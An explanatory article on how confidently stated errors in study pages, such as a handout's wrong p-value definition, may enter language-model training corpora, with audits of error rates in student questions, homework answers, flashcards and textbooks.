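# Confident errors in student-written and educational web pages as training data for language models

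## Study pages and how they become training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can run to trillions of words and comes largely from the public web. Part of that text comes from study pages, which are web pages written for or by learners, such as homework answers, flashcard sets, study guides, lecture notes and class handouts. Some study pages contain confident errors, which are false statements presented as fact with no source or sign of doubt. Models may learn these errors and later repeat them to users. No known study has tested this process from end to end on real study pages, but research on similar cases is relevant to many of the steps.

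### A handout on the chi-square test

A class handout on the chi-square test, which compares observed counts with the counts a theory predicts, contains such an error. One copy is on a blog under the title *Chi-Square Test*. In its worked example, a 3:1 ratio predicts 660 green and 220 yellow among 880 individuals. The handout correctly explains how to calculate the expected counts and the degrees of freedom, but it wrongly defines the p-value, which researchers use to judge the result, as the probability that the deviation from the expected counts is "due to chance alone".

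That definition is wrong. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, which here means that chance alone is at work. FORRT's *p value*, a glossary entry that quotes the American Statistical Association, gives the correct definition, and the University of Southern Queensland's *p Values* (2022), part of an open textbook, warns students against the reading that the handout teaches. Because the calculation assumes that chance alone is at work, it cannot also give the probability of that assumption. Suppose 1,000 classes count offspring from crosses in which the 3:1 ratio truly holds. About 50 of them will still get a p-value below 0.05. By the handout's definition, each of those 50 classes should conclude that there is less than a 5% probability that chance alone explains its result, even though chance explains all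 50 results.

The mistake is a definitional error, a confident error about what a term means. It is written in the same flat tone as the correct steps around it, and a student who does not already know the definition cannot spot it. The blog is public, so a crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them) can collect it. The usual filters would probably keep the text because it is clean English prose on an academic subject. It is unknown whether any particular model trained on this copy.

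### Kinds of study page and who checks them

On question-and-answer sites such as Brainly, students answer each other's homework questions. *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A* (2018) describes Brainly as a site for students from middle school to college that allowed at most two answers per question, and says answer quality varied so much that many questions never received a good answer. According to Brainly's help page *Received an incorrect answer*, users flag wrong answers after they are posted, and moderators then remove them. If a crawler copies the page before moderators remove a wrong answer, that answer stays in the crawled copy.

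Brainly's rules also affect how an error looks on the page. Brainly encourages users to answer only if they are sure, and in its guidelines for a great answer it calls for facts but rules out links to outside sources. As a result, answers lack hedges and references, so wrong ones tend to sound confident. Some answers carry an "expert verified" label, and Brainly invites users to report incorrect answers with that label too.

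Shared flashcards get even less checking. Quizlet, a flashcard site, says that students and teachers made most of its content for personal use and that users may come across errors. A user who finds an error can copy the set and correct the copy, which adds a second page to the web but leaves the original up. The original's author is not told about the mistake. Quizlet concedes that this arrangement is not ideal.

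Uploaded notes and course documents collect on sites such as Course Hero, Docsity and StuDocu. Course Hero alone hosts more than 217 million documents, according to *Pay to Win* (Ruffin, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Students can unlock more documents by paying or by uploading their own, so the sites reward uploads whether or not the notes are correct. The sites disclaim responsibility for what users upload. Copyright holders can demand that a site remove a document, but that procedure does not address errors such as a wrong formula. Some sites screen uploads. Studypool's *Why was my document(s) denied?* lists low quality, duplication and non-academic content as the usual grounds for rejection, where "low quality" covers documents that are incomplete, add no academic value or cannot serve as study material. A complete, tidy set of notes containing a false definition could still pass this screening.

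Paid homework solutions come with the strongest promises of quality. Quizlet describes its Expert Solutions as "written and verified by experts". Chegg, which sells homework help, says in its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026) that the step-by-step support in its main study product comes from AI, computational engines and subject matter experts. These are the companies' own accounts of their products, and an audit might find something different. Quizlet's standard high-school solutions are free, but much of its college-level material is for subscribers, and a crawler without a subscription ordinarily can't read paywalled pages. If this pattern is general, the most carefully checked study pages are the least likely to become training text.

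There is little documentation of who checks teachers' handouts, and often the only check is probably the teacher's own knowledge. Federation University's *A beginner's guide to the p-value* (2025), a help sheet for students, opens with a loose definition, saying that the p-value "determines" whether a result is meaningful or due to chance. It later warns, under common misconceptions, that a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, so the same sheet contains both a misleading sentence and much of its correction. Times Higher Education's *StuDocu* (2021) reported that students were uploading lecturers' handouts, slides and test questions together with their own notes, so a document filed as student work may be a teacher's. A teacher's handout may also include student work borrowed from the web.

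### From web page to training text

Developers of leading models mostly keep their training data secret, so open datasets give the clearest view of how web pages become training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these datasets in detail. FineWeb contains 15 trillion tokens, which are typically words or parts of words. Closed datasets may be built differently, though the main stages are likely to be similar.

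FineWeb is built from 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. A handout that stays online for years can appear in many of these snapshots. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers.

Next, software extracts the main text from the page's code, leaving out as many menus and as much boilerplate as it can. This can remove much of what would help a human reader judge the page's standing, such as a university's logo or the layout of a student forum. For instance, Brainly marks a reported answer in red, and plain text does not preserve colour.

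Filtering happens both before and after deduplication. In the first round, Penedo and colleagues removed adult sites with a blocklist, kept pages that a language classifier scored as English, and applied quality and repetition rules based on features such as word count and repeated characters. About 36 trillion tokens remained.

Deduplication then removes pages that are copies or near-copies of one another. The method, MinHash, breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and condenses these into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers match in at least one group. If *s* is the number of sequences the two documents share, divided by the number of different sequences in both together, the probability of a match is

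1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴.

This gives a match probability of more than 99.9% for *s* = 0.9, about 77% for *s* = 0.75, and about 5% for *s* = 0.5. If someone pastes the chi-square handout into a blog post that adds twice as much text, *s* is one third and the probability of a match falls to about 0.2%, so both copies of the wrong definition will almost certainly stay. A long flashcard set and its corrected copy may differ in only one card, so the software will almost certainly treat them as duplicates. It keeps one document from each cluster at random, so it is as likely to keep the error as the correction.

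Penedo and colleagues ended up deduplicating each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that appears unchanged in ten snapshots can therefore enter the corpus ten times.

For the later round of filtering, Penedo and colleagues drew on C4, an older web corpus whose rules drop lines without closing punctuation and discard documents that are very short or contain a curly bracket. Rules like these affect some study pages more than others. Flashcards often pair a term with a fragment that has no full stop, and pages of mathematics may contain curly brackets from the code for their formulas, while a handout in complete sentences passes. Some pipelines add an educational-quality filter, a classifier that scores pages by how useful they are for teaching and keeps those with high scores. None of the other steps checks the statements on a page against an outside source.

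### Next-token prediction

Pretraining usually takes the model through the finished corpus once or a few times. At each position in the text the model receives the tokens so far and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens).

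It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make the loss smaller.

After the words "due to" in the handout's definition, the next token is "chance". If the model gives that token a probability of 0.2, the loss (with natural logarithms) is about 1.61. If further training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.22. The loss depends only on the text and the model's probabilities, so the same improvement in prediction reduces the loss by the same amount whether the sentence is true or false.

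Frequency, by contrast, matters a great deal. Imagine 100 passages that begin identically, of which 70 go on to a correct definition and 30 to a wrong one. If the model gives the correct continuation probability *q* and the wrong one 1 − *q*, its average loss is

−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*),

which is smallest at *q* = 0.7. The best possible predictor of this text would produce the wrong definition 30% of the time. Real passages seldom begin identically, however, and the difference can help. A model may come to predict the wrong definition after text that resembles a class handout and the right one after text that resembles a statistics manual. Equal treatment by the loss does not settle what the model will answer when somebody asks it a plain question.

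Developers then train the model further, in stages that Penedo and colleagues say include fine-tuning on particular tasks and learning from human feedback. Truth can influence training directly at these stages, because a person who writes or rates an answer may know that a definition is wrong. But people can review answers to only a small share of the questions a model might be asked, and a rater who learned statistics from a similar handout could well approve the error.

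### The argument in five premises

The case for treating study pages as a source of error in language models, and for doing something about it, rests on five premises:

1. Study pages contain confident errors at a rate that matters.
2. These pages enter pretraining corpora in quantity.
3. Models absorb the errors.
4. Researchers can trace wrong answers from models back to these pages.
5. Weighting sources by reliability reduces the errors at an acceptable cost.

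Each premise could be false independently of the others. Errors may be rare, or so varied that no single false statement appears often. They may be common on sites that paywalls or filters mostly keep out of the corpora. A model trained on many incorrect handouts could still define the p-value correctly if better sources outnumber the handouts or if later training corrects the errors.

The claim about tracing is different because it concerns what anyone can show about a model's error. A model might well have learned the wrong definition from study pages even if no researcher can prove it, particularly if the same sentence also appears in textbooks and news articles. Jiacheng Liu, the lead researcher behind OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that links a model's output to its training text, told GeekWire that some training documents "just contain wrong things" and had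 misled the model. But Ai2's researchers do not claim that the tool proves a causal link. If tracing fails, the first three premises may still hold, and weighting may still work as long as developers can judge sources in some other way.

The premise about weighting is the hardest to meet in practice, because a developer has to estimate source reliability, the probability that a statement taken from a source is true, for a vast number of pages without checking each one. Authority, which depends on who wrote a source, who checked it and who vouches for it, is the obvious substitute, but an imperfect one. The MRCT Center's *Clinical Research Glossary* (2025), a reference work for people who take part in clinical research, presents the p-value as a tool for demonstrating that chance did not produce a finding, which no p-value can do. It adds that with a p-value of 0.05, 100 repetitions of a study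 would likely give the same results 95 times, which does not follow either. A scheme that simply favoured specialist institutions over student blogs would give this page and its errors more weight.

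## What counts as a confident error

To count confident errors, a researcher has to decide which sentences are both false and confident. Both judgments have borderline cases, and how the researcher settles them can change the error rate a great deal.

### Kinds of error

Confident errors on study pages come in several kinds, and one sentence can belong to more than one of them.

- A definitional error gives a term the wrong meaning, as the chi-square handout does with the p-value.
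- A factual error gets a date, number, name or event wrong.
- A faulty worked solution contains an invalid step, even if the final answer happens to be right. A student who cancels the sixes in 16/64 gets 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 16/62 into 1/2.
- An outdated statement used to be right. A page from 2005 that lists nine planets followed the usage of its time, but in 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition that excludes Pluto. If the page has no date, a reader will take the list as current.
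- A false attribution credits words or ideas to the wrong person. A study guide might quote Voltaire as promising to defend to the death someone's right to speak, a line that the biographer Evelyn Beatrice Hall wrote to sum up his attitude.

Researchers who classify errors have paid more attention to facts than to definitions. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei into 11 categories. Wrong names of people, places and organisations were the largest category, with 57 cases, and another 79 concerned numbers, dates and units. No category covers wrong definitions, perhaps because newspapers seldom define terms. *AutoData* (2026), a paper on automated selection of training text, uses factual errors and reasoning errors as separate features of a document. The handout's definition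 of the p-value fits neither label well, so a checker that looks mainly for wrong names, dates and numbers could easily miss the error.

### What falls outside the definition

A misprint counts as a confident error unless the reader can see that it is a misprint. One of the Nikkei corrections concerned a date printed as "11th 1st" instead of November 1st, which any reader would recognize as a mistake. Another changed "two tons" to 20,000 tons. That may also have been a typing error, but "two tons" looks like an ordinary fact, so it counts as a confident error whatever its cause.

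A hedged guess, such as "I think it was 1812, but check", is also not a confident error, because the writer has warned the reader. The warning has to be on the page, since a reader cannot see how sure the writer was. Hefter (2026), in *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, asked 157 psychology students to judge six false statements about a p-value and rate their certainty from 0 to 4. Hefter counted each rating as positive if the answer was right and negative if it was wrong, then averaged the results for each student. Although 98.1% of the students made at least one mistake, only 35.7% had an average below zero. Many of the mistakes were therefore closer to guesses than to firm beliefs. If those students had written their guesses on flashcards without a hedge, readers could not have told the cards from those of students who were certain.

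Disputed claims need separate treatment. A study guide that names a single cause for the fall of the Roman Empire overstates how much historians agree, but a checker cannot simply mark the claim false.

Teaching simplifications are harder to separate from errors. "Negative numbers have no square roots" is false if taken literally, because they have complex square roots, but it is true if the class is working only with real numbers. One possible test is to add the condition the teacher left unsaid and check whether the sentence becomes true. A simplification passes this test, though it can still mislead on a web page if readers can't tell which class it was for.

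### The p-value in numbers

The American Statistical Association's definition, in Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, ties the p-value to a specified statistical model. In the handout's example that model is the 3:1 ratio, with its expected counts of 660 and 220. Suppose a class counts 634 green and 246 yellow. Then

χ² = (634 − 660)²/660 + (246 − 220)²/220 ≈ 4.10,

which, with one degree of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.043. If the 3:1 ratio is true, about 4.3% of samples of this size will deviate from it at least this far. By the handout's definition, there would instead be a 4.3% probability that this deviation is due to chance alone.

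That second probability depends on what else could have produced the counts. Suppose the only alternative is 13:3, a ratio that some pairs of interacting genes produce, and that the two ratios seemed equally likely beforehand. A 13:3 ratio predicts 715 green and 165 yellow, much further from what the class counted than the 3:1 prediction is. The counts are about 500 million times more probable under 3:1, so the deviation is almost certainly due to chance alone, even though the p-value is 0.043. An alternative chosen afterward to match the counts perfectly would lower the probability of chance alone to about 12%, which is still almost three times the p-value.

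The same gap appears across many experiments. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, imagined 1,000 tests, 100 of which involve a real effect and have an 80% chance of detecting it. Researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. At that threshold, 80 of the 100 tests with a real effect will come out significant, and so will 5% of the other 900, which is 45. Chance therefore accounts for 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36%.

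Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, objected that scientists' hypotheses are right far more often than 10% of the time. Eleven senior colleagues whom they asked put the figure for their own hypotheses at about 70% on average. Their objection changes the result but doesn't rescue the wrong definition, as the expected numbers for different shares of real effects show:

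| Real effects in 1,000 tests | Real effects detected | Significant by chance alone | Share of significant results due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 550 | 440 | 22.5 | 5% |

Every row uses a threshold of 0.05. The share due to chance is close to 5% only when slightly more than half of the tested effects are real, and a reader who sees a single p-value cannot know whether that is the case.

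### Thirty psychology textbooks

Printed textbooks contain the same mistake. In *Failing Grade*, Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019) examined how 30 introductory psychology textbooks, including the best-selling ones in the United States and Canada, present statistical significance. They coded definitions, which the books set in bold, italics or a different colour, separately from explanations. If a book defined the term in several places, they chose the version most central to a reader's experience, favouring the main text over sidebars, appendices and glossaries. Three coders who had all taught the subject coded every book independently, then met to discuss their disagreements.

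The coders looked for seven known fallacies and put anything else in an eighth category. The odds-against-chance fallacy is the belief that a significant result has a less than 5% likelihood of being due to chance, which is the handout's error applied to the significance threshold. The meaningfulness fallacy is the belief that a significant result confirms the researcher's hypothesis.

Of the 30 books, 28 defined or explained statistical significance, and 25 of those 28 (89%) contained at least one fallacy. The odds-against-chance fallacy appeared in 20 of the 25 definitions and 24 of the 28 explanations. (The paper once gives the number of explanations as 25, but the percentage beside it shows this is a misprint.) The coders judged each book only on statistical significance, so the result doesn't measure how often the same books are wrong about memory or perception. Cassidy and colleagues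 suggest that the books' authors may have used similar sources, which would help explain why so many made the same mistake. They also point out that students who misunderstand significance may be "accurately recalling incorrect pedagogy".

### Pegler's defence of the wording

Pegler (2019), in *Failing grade, or a C+?*, partly defended the textbooks, arguing that their authors may know the technical definition and use "due to chance" as shorthand for beginners. If the null hypothesis is true and a study still finds a difference, that difference did arise by chance. A small p-value means that such differences are rare when the null hypothesis is true, so Pegler argued that it might be acceptable to say that the likelihood of chance is small. On this view the wording deserves a C+. Pegler added that the researchers could have asked the textbook authors why they chose it.

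Some writers may have been simplifying on purpose, but there is reason to doubt that they all knew better. *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals* cites an earlier survey in which only 6 of 30 academics who taught statistics judged six statements about a p-value correctly. In any case, a reader sees the same sentence whether the writer was simplifying or mistaken.

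Pegler's inference has some support if it is stated without a number. Downey (2015) similarly argued that a small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation and the other explanations more likely. Krueger and Heck (2017), in *The Heuristic Value of p in Inductive Statistical Inference*, ran 100,000 simulated experiments and found that the null hypothesis tended to be less probable when the p-value was lower. But at a p-value of 0.05, the probability that the null hypothesis was true was about 0.39, nearly eight times what the textbook wording implies. If 13:3 is the only alternative, even the version without a number fails, because chance is almost certainly the explanation despite the small p-value.

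The wording also fails the test for simplifications. Restoring the missing condition gives "if chance alone is at work, the probability that the result is due to chance", and that probability is always 100%. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list the chance reading among statements they reject as not even "true enough for practical purposes". Beginners don't need it either. In *Evaluating Assessment and Research*, a psychology text from W. W. Norton, the question is what the chances of the result would be "if nothing were really going on", which is just as easy to follow and keeps the condition.

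The textbook definitions are wrong, but Pegler's objection still matters for anyone who reports an error rate. If the coders had accepted the chance wording, they would have counted only two or three of the 25 definitions as wrong instead of 22. The error rate for the explanations would have fallen less, since 10 of the 28 also contained the meaningfulness fallacy.

A stricter reading would raise the rate. *Ten simple rules for getting started with statistics in graduate school* defines the p-value as the probability of obtaining the observed dataset if the null hypothesis were true, leaving out "or more extreme". *A nomogram for P values* lists that definition as a misinterpretation. The omission also changes the number. Under a 3:1 ratio, the probability of counting exactly 634 green is about 0.4%, roughly a tenth of the p-value. W. W. Norton's plain question omits the same words. Adding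 them would make both sentences correct, so they are closer to simplifications than the chance definition is, but a strict coder would still count them as errors.

### Authority and reliability

The textbooks were unreliable on this topic, even though a best-selling textbook from an established publisher has far more authority than a student's flashcards. Three of the 25 textbook definitions (12%) contained no fallacy.

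Editing probably makes textbooks more reliable overall, since editors can catch misprints and look up dates. It helps much less when the author, the reviewers and the editor all learned the same wrong definition. Reliability can therefore vary by topic within one book, and the publisher's name doesn't indicate which topics are reliable.

A source with less authority can also be more accurate. A course handout on a University of Wisconsin psychology site is more accurate than most of the textbooks, despite one incomplete sentence. It reproduces two pages from Cassidy and colleagues with a typed note that defines the p-value correctly, including both the null hypothesis and "more extreme". The note's next sentence repeats the definition without the null hypothesis. A coder who reads the two sentences together would accept the note, while one who judges each sentence alone would record an error.

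### Three hard cases

Iwamoto and colleagues give "The Tokyo Olympics were held in 2020" as an example of a factual error, because the Games took place in 2021. The full sentence is a confident error, but a flashcard with "Tokyo Olympics" on one side and "2020" on the other is less clear, because the official name remained Tokyo 2020 and "2020" may refer to the name. A page from 2019 that gives 2020 as the date of the coming Games was correct about the plan at the time and is now outdated.

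Confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity, are a subtler case. *Do undergraduate psychology statistics textbooks make connections to their underlying epistemological basis?* (2025) classes as incorrect the idea that a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The 95% means that if a study were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. A handout that makes the probability claim about intervals in general passes the test for simplifications, because adding "before the data are collected" makes it true. But if the handout also says there is a 95% probability that the average height lies between 160 and 170 centimetres, that sentence is a confident error under the standard method, because the data have already been collected and the condition no longer applies.

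Geographers have not settled which river is the longest. The length of a river depends on which headwater and which mouth the surveyors choose, and some measurements put the Amazon ahead of the Nile. Iwamoto and colleagues use "the Amazon" as a wrong answer and "the Nile" as the correction, as many answer keys would. A flashcard with either answer makes a disputed claim, but a researcher who used such a key would record only "the Amazon" as an error.

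## How often study materials are wrong

Few researchers have checked study pages for correctness. The most careful error counts come from a similar kind of text, the multiple-choice questions that university students write for their classmates on PeerWise, a free online platform from the University of Auckland. A student writes a question, marks one option as correct and adds an explanation. Classmates answer, rate and comment on the question. Each class has its own question bank, so these are not public web pages, but learners write them with little involvement from teachers.

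### Physics questions

In *Assessing the quality of a student-generated question repository*, Bates, Galloway and colleagues (2013) audited 602 questions written by students in two first-year physics courses at the University of Edinburgh. The students wrote the questions over two academic years for credit, typically 2–3% of their course mark. Before the first assignment, they spent 90 minutes of class time learning to write good questions. Asked informally, students said that one question and its solution typically took one to two hours.

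Of the 602 questions, 453 (75%) met every criterion for high quality. The coders rejected only 5% of the 602, about 30 questions, as incorrect or seriously flawed, and other students had already identified the mistake in more than half of these cases. A question could also miss the high-quality standard because it tested only recall, was unclear, had fewer than two plausible wrong options, lacked a sufficient explanation or was obviously plagiarized.

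The two coders were final-year undergraduates working on honours projects. They did not work through every numerical problem, and they accepted an answer if it was "most likely" correct. They could also see the author's solution and the classmates' comments, which made them more likely to catch a mistake that a comment had pointed out than an arithmetic slip that nobody had mentioned. So the 5% is probably too low, and classmates probably noticed a smaller share of the mistakes than the audit suggests.

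An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 60 of the 602 questions were wrong and classmates had commented on 17 of them. If the coders caught all 17 but only 13 of the other 43, they would report that 30 questions, or 5% of the total, were wrong and that classmates had noticed more than half of them. In fact, 10% of the questions would be wrong, and classmates would have noticed 28% of those.

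A question could meet every criterion and still contain a false statement, because the lowest passing level for an explanation required a correct answer but allowed parts of the explanation to be unclear or incorrect.

### Chemistry questions

Galloway and Burns (2014), in *Doing it for themselves*, applied very similar criteria to 420 questions by first-year chemistry students at the University of Nottingham, half from 2012 and half from 2013. The task was worth 5% of the module mark, and these students also had an introductory session on writing questions. Burns, who had taken the same modules, coded the questions, and Galloway reviewed a random selection. The student's own answer was wrong in 4% of the questions, and 86% met all the criteria.

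*Selecting student-authored questions for summative assessments* (Huang, Hancock and colleagues, 2021) cites both audits as finding that about 5% of student questions were "fundamentally incorrect". The rounding matters little, since a difference between 4% and 5% could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. But "fundamentally incorrect" is stronger than the Edinburgh evidence supports, because the 5% there includes questions with other serious flaws and the coders did not solve every problem.

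The Nottingham audit also came close to measuring mistakes that many students share. About 28 classmates answered each question, so Burns could compare the answer given by the question's author with the most popular one. The coding scheme had a separate level for questions where the author was right and the most popular answer was wrong, but the summary figures combine these with questions where both were right. A class that mostly picks the same wrong option could later produce many study pages with the same error.

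Fergus, Hirani and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Engagement*, compared graded and ungraded work at the University of Hertfordshire. Pharmacy and pharmaceutical science students wrote questions without credit, while for biochemistry students the task was worth 20% of the module mark. All of them first attended a workshop on writing questions. Two researchers coded 949 questions from three years:

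| Class | Questions coded | Wrong answers | Inadequate explanations | Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungraded, 2015 | 292 | 9 (3%) | 8% | First |
| Ungraded, 2016 | 258 | 7 (3%) | 38% | Second |
| Ungraded, 2017 | 290 | 19 (7%) | 39% | Second |
| Graded, 2015 | 50 | 2 (4%) | 14% | First |
| Graded, 2016 | 26 | 0 | 15% | Second |
| Graded, 2017 | 33 | 0 | 44% | Second |

Overall, 4.2% of the ungraded questions and 1.8% of the graded ones had wrong answers. The graded students had a reason to be careful, because their marks depended partly on factual correctness, but there were too few questions to show whether grading reduces errors. If the graded students' true error rate had been 4.2%, their 109 questions would have contained four or five errors on average, and finding only two would not be unusual.

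The explanations look much worse than the answers. In the graded class of 2017, the coder found no wrong answers but judged 44% of the explanations inadequate. That category includes trivial, flippant and unhelpful explanations as well as wrong reasoning, so not all of them contained false statements. The ratings also depend on the coder. Among the ungraded classes, the share of inadequate explanations rose from 8% to 38% in the year the second coder took over, even though both coders had practised with the same experienced colleague until their ratings were consistent. The true rate of false explanations could therefore be far below 44%. But an audit that checks only the marked answer misses all of them, and a language model trains on the explanation as well as the answer.

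### Coaching, grades and classmates

The students in these three audits had help that most writers of study pages don't have. All of them were coached, and those at Edinburgh and Nottingham, unlike those at Hertfordshire, also earned course credit. Someone who types a quick homework answer for a stranger usually gets neither. Bates and colleagues suspected that their coaching had improved the questions, but they had no uncoached group for comparison.

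Earlier studies give somewhat higher error rates. Bottomley and Denny (2011) studied 107 second-year biomedical students, who earned credit for writing questions. According to Bates and colleagues, more than 90% of the questions were correct, and other students identified about half of the incorrect ones. Most of the questions tested recall or basic understanding, so they resemble flashcards more than the physics problems do. Bates and colleagues add that earlier studies of question quality do not describe substantial coaching. Fergus and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Denny and colleagues in which 11% of questions had incorrect answers, which students noticed and corrected.

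These results fit the idea that uncoached students make more mistakes, but they also came from different subjects, students and coders. "More than 90% correct" could also mean an error rate of 5%. It is reasonable to expect more errors on ordinary study pages than in the coached classes, though nobody has measured how many more.

PeerWise questions also benefit from correction by classmates, which web pages may not. Assignments typically require students to answer and comment on other people's questions, so many readers have a reason to look for mistakes. These readers can also be wrong. In one exchange that Fergus and colleagues reproduce, a student objected to an answer because they thought the carbon atoms in acetylene form a double bond, and so named the wrong type of bonding orbital. Another student replied with the correct type, which follows from acetylene's triple bond. An auditor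 who counted every objection as an error in the original question would mark correct answers like this one as wrong.

### Homework answers

The homework site Brainly has far more material than any class question bank, but much less is known about its accuracy. *Evaluating the Quality of Educational Answers in Community Question-Answering* (2016) describes more than 10 million answers by over 3 million users of Brainly's American and Polish sites. The researchers used them to build a classifier that identified high-quality answers with more than 83% accuracy.

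That figure is the share of Brainly answers that the classifier sorted correctly, not the share that are right. A classifier that sorts 830 of 1,000 answers correctly has an accuracy of 83%, whether 800 of the answers are high-quality or only 300. High quality is also a broader standard than correctness, since a correct answer can be badly explained.

*Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A* cites an earlier study that put Brainly's deletion rate as high as 30%. Moderators remove irrelevant answers as well as inaccurate ones, so the error rate among deleted answers is unknown. Moderators also miss mistakes. The deletion rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the answers that stay online, which a crawler is most likely to collect, are wrong.

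The share of answers that moderators delete does not determine the error rate among those that stay online. Suppose users post 100 answers and moderators delete 30, of which 15 are wrong and 15 are irrelevant. If those 15 were three quarters of all the wrong answers, 5 wrong answers remain among the 70 still online, an error rate of about 7%. If they were only half, 15 remain and the rate is about 21%. Deleted answers may never enter a training corpus.

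For the same 2018 study, researchers collected the five most recent Brainly answers from each of 55 users, less two that one user deleted. By the time they recorded the feedback, users or moderators had deleted 6 of the remaining 273, or about 2%. That is far below 30%, but the two figures measure different things because the sample could not include answers that had disappeared before the researchers collected it, and some of the others may have disappeared later. The participants were also unusual. They were adults with an average age of 24 who had answered at least five questions in the past month and had volunteered for a study of their answers, whereas Brainly also serves middle-school and high-school students.

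Feedback on the site reveals little about which answers are right. Of the 267 answers that remained, 42.7% had no feedback of any kind, and only 20.2% had a comment. Users had rated 116 of them, and the ratings were overwhelmingly favourable:

| Stars | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| 5 | 87.1% |
| 4 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 5.2% |

The share of one-star ratings, 5.2%, is an unreliable estimate of the share of answers that were wrong. A student who needed help with a problem may be unable to check the solution, and may give five stars to an answer that is clear and quick. More than half of the answers had no rating.

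The researchers also paid online workers to rate the answers. When the workers gave star ratings without set criteria, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.23 with those of Brainly's users, where 1 means perfect agreement. When the workers used set criteria, their ratings of a sample of 50 answers had a correlation of 0.62 with the researchers' ratings. Stars from Brainly's users are therefore a poor guide to how an outsider would judge an answer.

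The researchers' own ratings of those 50 answers averaged 4.25 out of 5 for being "appropriate", which meant relevant, accurate and complete. This is the closest thing to a human accuracy check on Brainly in these studies, but it doesn't give an error rate, because the same average could come from many answers with small omissions or a few that were completely wrong. No known study has checked a random sample of Brainly answers against a reliable source and published the share that were false.

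### Flashcards

No known study has checked a sample of student flashcards for correctness either. For *Design of Learner-Created Electronic Flashcards in Undergraduate Medical Education*, Rajpurkar, Barrison and colleagues (2026) drew 1,179 cards at random from six sets that medical students use in Anki, a flashcard program. The sets ranged from about 12,000 to 31,000 cards, and five were top recommendations in an online community of medical students. Two researchers classified every card by subject, the kind of knowledge it tested and the kind of thinking it required, but not by whether it was correct. On average, 80% of the cards in a set asked only for recall.

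The researchers did not assess whether the cards were factually accurate, though they call accuracy a key measure of quality. They suggest that students and teachers could improve accuracy by making cards together. A follow-up study could check the same sample, but checking medical cards takes expertise that classifying them may not require.

Students' beliefs about accuracy are better documented. Zung, Imundo and Pan (2022) surveyed 901 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, for *How do college students use digital flashcards during self-regulated learning?*, and 701 of them had used digital flashcards. Of these users, 87.3% considered the cards they made themselves very or extremely accurate, but only 38.0% said the same of cards made by others. They still spent more than half of their flashcard time on other people's cards, and 86.2% found such sets by searching the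 web.

These are opinions, and they are hard to reconcile. When students share cards they trust, those cards become ready-made cards for someone else, and 24.1% of the users made their cards public. Unless students share mainly their worst cards, they are probably too confident about their own cards, too suspicious of other people's, or both.

The survey also suggests that copying is one way errors spread. On average, students copied and pasted the information on their cards 36.7% of the time, transcribed it word for word 36.4% of the time, and used their own words only 26.8% of the time. Copying prevents some new mistakes but preserves any already in the source. If many students copy the same wrong definition from a handout or textbook, their sets will all contain the same error.

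In the Tech & Learning article *Tech Tools Can Provide Premade Flashcards For Students*, survey co-author Steven Pan said that some ready-made sets are very good while others contain "inaccuracies or even outright misinformation". He gave no figure for how many sets have errors. The experiments discussed tested whether students learn more by making their own cards and did not measure how often existing cards are wrong.

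### Paid solutions

No published error rate is known for paid homework solutions. A large audit of Chegg measured the availability of answers rather than their accuracy. Times Higher Education's *Researchers find exam answers for half their modules on Chegg* (2024) reported that engineers at Queensland University of Technology searched the site for assessment questions from 41 of their own subjects. They found answers to questions from more than half of the subjects and almost 1,200 exact matches, nearly 400 of them from a single subject.

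The engineers wanted to know how useful the site was for cheating, so they recorded whether questions had answers and how fast the answers arrived. By 2020, half of the mechanical engineering questions received a response within about 84 minutes, down from 216 minutes in 2015. Chegg called the data stale and disputed the assumption that students who post questions are cheating rather than learning. Questions like these would suit an accuracy audit, because the university's teachers presumably know the right answers.

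The available evidence on accuracy is anecdotal. In Langara College's *How Students Cheat with Chegg Study* (2020), an instructor describes solutions that range from well explained to "wildly incorrect" and says Chegg's reviews show that incorrect solutions are common. These reviews cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because dissatisfied customers may be more likely to write them.

The instructor's account does identify a plausible cause of errors. Several students may post versions of a question that differ by one number or word, and an expert who overlooks the change may give them all the same solution. A solution that is correct for one version can then give the wrong answer to another. Someone who checks only that each step follows from the last would miss the mistake.

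### Textbooks and encyclopedias

Edited sources contain errors too, but audits often focus on topics where the auditors expect to find them. *Psychology textbooks still misrepresent famous experiments and controversial debates* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by psychologists Jeffrey Brown and Christopher Ferguson, who asked psychology professors which topics introductory textbooks covered poorly. They chose 11 topics from the 34 responses to their 393 invitations, then rated the coverage in 16 textbooks available in 2018 and 18 newer ones in 2023.

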